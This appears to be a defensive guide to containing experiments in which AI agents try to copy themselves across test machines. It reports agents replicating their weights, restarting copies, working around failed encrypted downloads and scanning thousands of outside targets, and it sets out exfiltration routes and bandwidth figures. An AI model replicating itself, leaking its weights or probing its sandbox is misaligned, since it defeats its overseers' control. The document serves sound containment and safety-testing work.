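A model's weights are far larger than any virus, but an agent may not have to copy them from its own machine, because it can download a public copy or call a model on a remote server.

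Current guidance on test environments usually keeps the model outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes evaluation software that runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a similar design for Hawk, METR's own system, where the sandbox never holds the key needed to call the model. This design suits the first agent, but a working copy on B has its own model and harness inside the sandbox, so its commands never pass through the outside program. A monitor placed there, or a person approving each command, would miss everything the copies do, so the team also has to watch the network and the machines.

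### Deciding how much to test

The team should first test the agent's skills separately. Cohen's 1984 estimate of how a virus would spread, made without using one, is a precedent for trying the safer method first. The precedent applies only partly to agents, because an agent that passes each test may still fail to combine the steps.

In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took full control of its target nine times but never found its own weights. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in 27 runs but started the inference software in only 16. Researchers can test that last step, starting the inference software, on a single disconnected machine.

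If the agent passes, the team can still leave out the break-in, since it is studying copying. To avoid telling the agent to attack anything, the team can give it a login for B, much as Pan and colleagues gave their agent access to a second device, and leave a login for C on B.

The team can also run the two stages separately. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had full control of a target in Air and colleagues' tests, it produced a responding copy 30 percent of the time at the first stage (9 of 30) and 9 percent at the second (10 of 107). The chance of both in one run is about 2.8 percent, and the chance of at least one complete success in n runs is

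1 − (1 − 0.028)^n.

The chance reaches 95 percent at about 106 runs. If the team saves a snapshot of B after a success and starts the second stage from there, about 12 runs of the first stage and 34 of the second give the same chance. This takes less than half as many runs, and no run involves more than two machines. These figures are only a planning guide, because a different harness could change both rates.

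### Who must agree

Cohen and Duff both experimented on computers whose users had mostly not agreed, and consent is just as necessary when testing an AI agent. An agent can affect anything on a machine it controls, so the team needs agreement from the machines' owners, the people who run the network, anyone with data on either, and any cloud company it rents hardware from. Far fewer people need to agree if the machines hold nobody else's data.

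Under AISI's toolkit, the technical leads and a senior person responsible for the work decide together how much isolation each test needs. Security staff should also know about the test, so that they take an alarm seriously. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* gives another reason to tell them. The Toronto team asked university officials to help defend its equipment against outsiders who might want the worm.

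The approval should name one model and one harness, and expire when either changes. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access. After its July incident, it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### What the agent may reach

GQ's rule of blocking outgoing connections by default applies to this test without exceptions. Unlike botnet malware, an agent with its own weights needs no outside contact, so the team can disconnect the cables, as the University of Calgary did.

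The team therefore puts A, B and C on a network switch with no link to anything else, and runs the agent in a virtual machine on each. The virtual machines are a weaker barrier than usual because the model needs GPUs. METR's *Isolation Levels* says that none of Hawk's hardened runtimes, which put an extra barrier between a sandbox and the host's operating system, can give a sandbox access to a GPU, so a sandbox that needs one runs as an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or by using dedicated machines. The team should assume that the agent might take over a server, so each server should have no other work, saved passwords, wireless equipment or route out of the test network.

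A fourth server on the same switch holds copies of the inference software and the weights, for agents that try to download them. The team should decide in advance whether a downloaded copy counts as a success, and report downloaded copies separately from other copies.

Before the first run, a person should install the model on B by hand, using only what the agent will have. A set-up error in Toronto made one of the 33 machines impossible to break into in 10 of the 15 runs, which spoiled the results for that machine. A broken task can also lead an agent to look for targets outside the test, as in one of Anthropic's incidents, where the model scanned about 9,000 of them.

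A test with a hosted model needs one network connection, to the model itself, and Anthropic advises keeping the access keys outside the sandbox. The team should also switch off web search and other tools that run on the model company's computers because, as METR points out, the sandbox's network rules do not apply to them.

Allowing access to even a few trusted websites could let an agent send data out of the sandbox. Hawk normally lets a sandbox only read from permitted sites, but METR notes that the requested web addresses can carry data. At four kilobytes per request, an agent would need about 30 million requests to send 119 gigabytes but only 250 to send a one-megabyte harness.

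### When a bandwidth cap helps

The time to move a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. For this agent's weights, 119 gigabytes is 952 gigabits:

952 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 952 seconds ≈ 16 minutes

952 gigabits ÷ 0.01 gigabits per second = 95,200 seconds ≈ 26 hours

The table compares this with a one-megabyte harness and with a 27-billion-parameter model, assuming about one byte per parameter, as in the larger model. Real transfers take somewhat longer.

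| Link speed | 119 GB of weights | 27 GB of weights | 1 MB harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes | 4 minutes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 hours | 36 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 hours | 6 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 11 days | 2.5 days | 8 seconds |

A cap on traffic leaving the laboratory helps most when the weights are secret, because a copy outside can then get them only from the laboratory. The cap should limit the total amount of data as well as the speed. At 10 megabits per second, a run lasting a week, like those in Toronto, could leak the 119-gigabyte file six times over. One type of virtual machine in Hawk shuts down after transferring a total of about 8.6 gigabytes, which is too little to send out the full weights of either model in the table.

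A cap on outbound data does little to prevent replication if the model's weights are public or the agent calls a remote model, because the agent then needs to copy out only its harness, which is much smaller than the weights.

Limiting bandwidth between the test machines would slow the agent's spread and give staff more time to react, but it could also cause a capable agent to fail. Air and colleagues found that many replication failures came from transfers timing out or the agent running out of context, not from a lack of ability. The team should therefore keep the internal links at 1 gigabit per second and rely on the lack of an outside connection for containment.

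### Proving that the isolation works

An independent inspection, like Aycock's at Calgary, is just as useful for AI agents. Somebody with administrator rights on A, B and C should try to:

- contact an outside machine by name and by address, over both versions of the internet protocol (IPv4 and IPv6);
- fetch a web page with and without encryption;
- log in to the host servers and their management ports;
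- do all of this again from a container started inside each virtual machine.

The last check comes from an oversight by a Toronto team. Their agent started a container that lacked the laboratory's security certificate, so its encrypted downloads failed. The agent worked out the cause and switched to unencrypted downloads. The team's proxy handled these safely, but the team had not expected a container with different settings from the machine it ran on.

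The inspector also needs to know that the checks can detect a leak. The team can connect a spare computer outside the boundary, deliberately open a path to it, and see whether the checks detect the path and the alarm goes off. It should then close the path and repeat the checks before every run. The team has to run the checks on the equipment it will use for the test, because METR warns that some of Hawk's network protections do not apply when a researcher runs the same test locally in Docker.

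An AI agent can look for gaps in the laboratory, which a virus could not do, so the inspection used for viruses is no longer sufficient. Anthropic recommends a supervised escape attempt in which the model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Evaluators may run a test thousands of times, so one failed escape attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, and Anthropic advises probing at length.

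METR recommends launching one small run before the rest. The team's launch program should not start a run if a required control is missing. Hawk works this way at its strict level, and Walker's PERVADE similarly copied nothing when its checks failed.

### Limiting growth

Built-in limits like those in the Xerox and Morris worms are only partly useful for AI agents, because an agent may remove even a limit that works perfectly. The Toronto team stored the first agent's code on a disk that the hypervisor made read-only, but this could not protect the code of copies on other machines.

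The number of machines is a better limit. Only B and C can receive a copy, whatever the agent does to its code. Each has two 80-gigabyte GPUs, which is enough memory for only one copy of the 119-gigabyte weights. But several agents can share one running model, so the hardware does not limit the number of harnesses.

Since Air and colleagues' agents took up to an hour per replication, a two-hour limit on each stage should be long enough. The host servers should enforce it by pausing the virtual machines.

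### Stopping the run

The separate control program behind the Xerox stop packet is only a partial model for this test, because the team cannot count on each copy of the agent to listen for a command. The team should pause all the virtual machines from their hosts, which also preserves the machines' memory for inspection, and have power switches ready in case an agent has taken over a host.

Two people should be present during every run, and each should have the authority to stop it without the other's agreement. The hour that AISI needed would be too long here, because Air and colleagues' agents could have made one or two copies in that time. The team should aim to stop a run within a minute or two, and should rehearse with a harmless program that restarts itself, as some of the Toronto copies did.

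The staff also need written conditions for stopping:

- any traffic crosses the boundary;
- an agent gets into a host server;
- a monitor fails;
- a copy appears on a machine outside the current stage.

A blocked attempt to reach a public repository is not on the list, because the agent may only be looking for its weights, but the staff should still record it.

### Counting copies and cleaning up

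The team needs two counts, one for the result and one for safety. For the result, the team counts a copy on B if its model answers a request. Air and colleagues used that standard for a single replication, but for a chain they also required the copy to launch the next agent. The second stage starts from a snapshot of B with A switched off, so it also tests whether the copy can work without the original.

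The safety count should include every machine that holds any part of the agent, working or not. The Xerox worm's limit failed because it did not count crashed machines.

Duff's method of searching for known code would only partly work here. The team can search for files that match the original weights, but an agent may have compressed or converted its copies. The harness is harder to recognise because it can vary between copies. Air and colleagues' copies differed in their folders, start-up scripts and settings. The team should also examine the paused machines' disks from outside for unexpectedly large files, scheduled tasks and new user accounts.

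Backups and software distribution would cause the same trouble here as they did for Duff, so the team should turn both off before the first run. After the test, it should wipe A, B, C and the download server, restore them from clean images, and delete the snapshots or lock them away. Stray copies of the harness, prompt and start-up scripts matter more than a stray copy of the public weights, which is not a hazard by itself, and they are much easier to overlook.

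With a sealed network, the team can also clean up without outside help. After its July incident, AISI had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what an agent had left there and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

### What to publish

Cohen refused to publish virus code. That precedent applies only partly to AI agents, because anyone can already download the weights and many general-purpose harnesses. Air and colleagues published their prompts, set-up scripts and records of their runs. The Toronto team withheld its worm but planned to release the test network and document its containment.

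For the three-machine test, the team should publish its containment plan, the results of the isolation checks, how many runs reached each step, and any mistakes. It can reasonably withhold tools that greatly raised the success rate. It should decide what to publish before the first run, so that the wish to show off a striking result doesn't affect the decision.

An outside reviewer should see the plan before the runs and the complete records afterwards. Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal omissions. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

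### Checklist for a reviewer

A missing answer about isolation or stopping is enough reason to withhold approval.

- Could a test of a single skill answer the question?
- Have all the owners and operators agreed in writing, and does the approval name the model and the harness?
- Does anything link the test machines to another network, including wireless equipment, management ports, backups and software updates?
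- Did someone with administrator rights test every route out, and did the alarm detect a deliberate opening?
- How many copies could the hardware hold if the agent removed every limit in its own code?
- Who can stop the run alone, and how long did it take in rehearsal?
- Will the safety count include failed, stopped and restarting copies?
- Who will check the clean-up, and where will the snapshots and harness be a month later?
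- What will the team publish if the agent succeeds?
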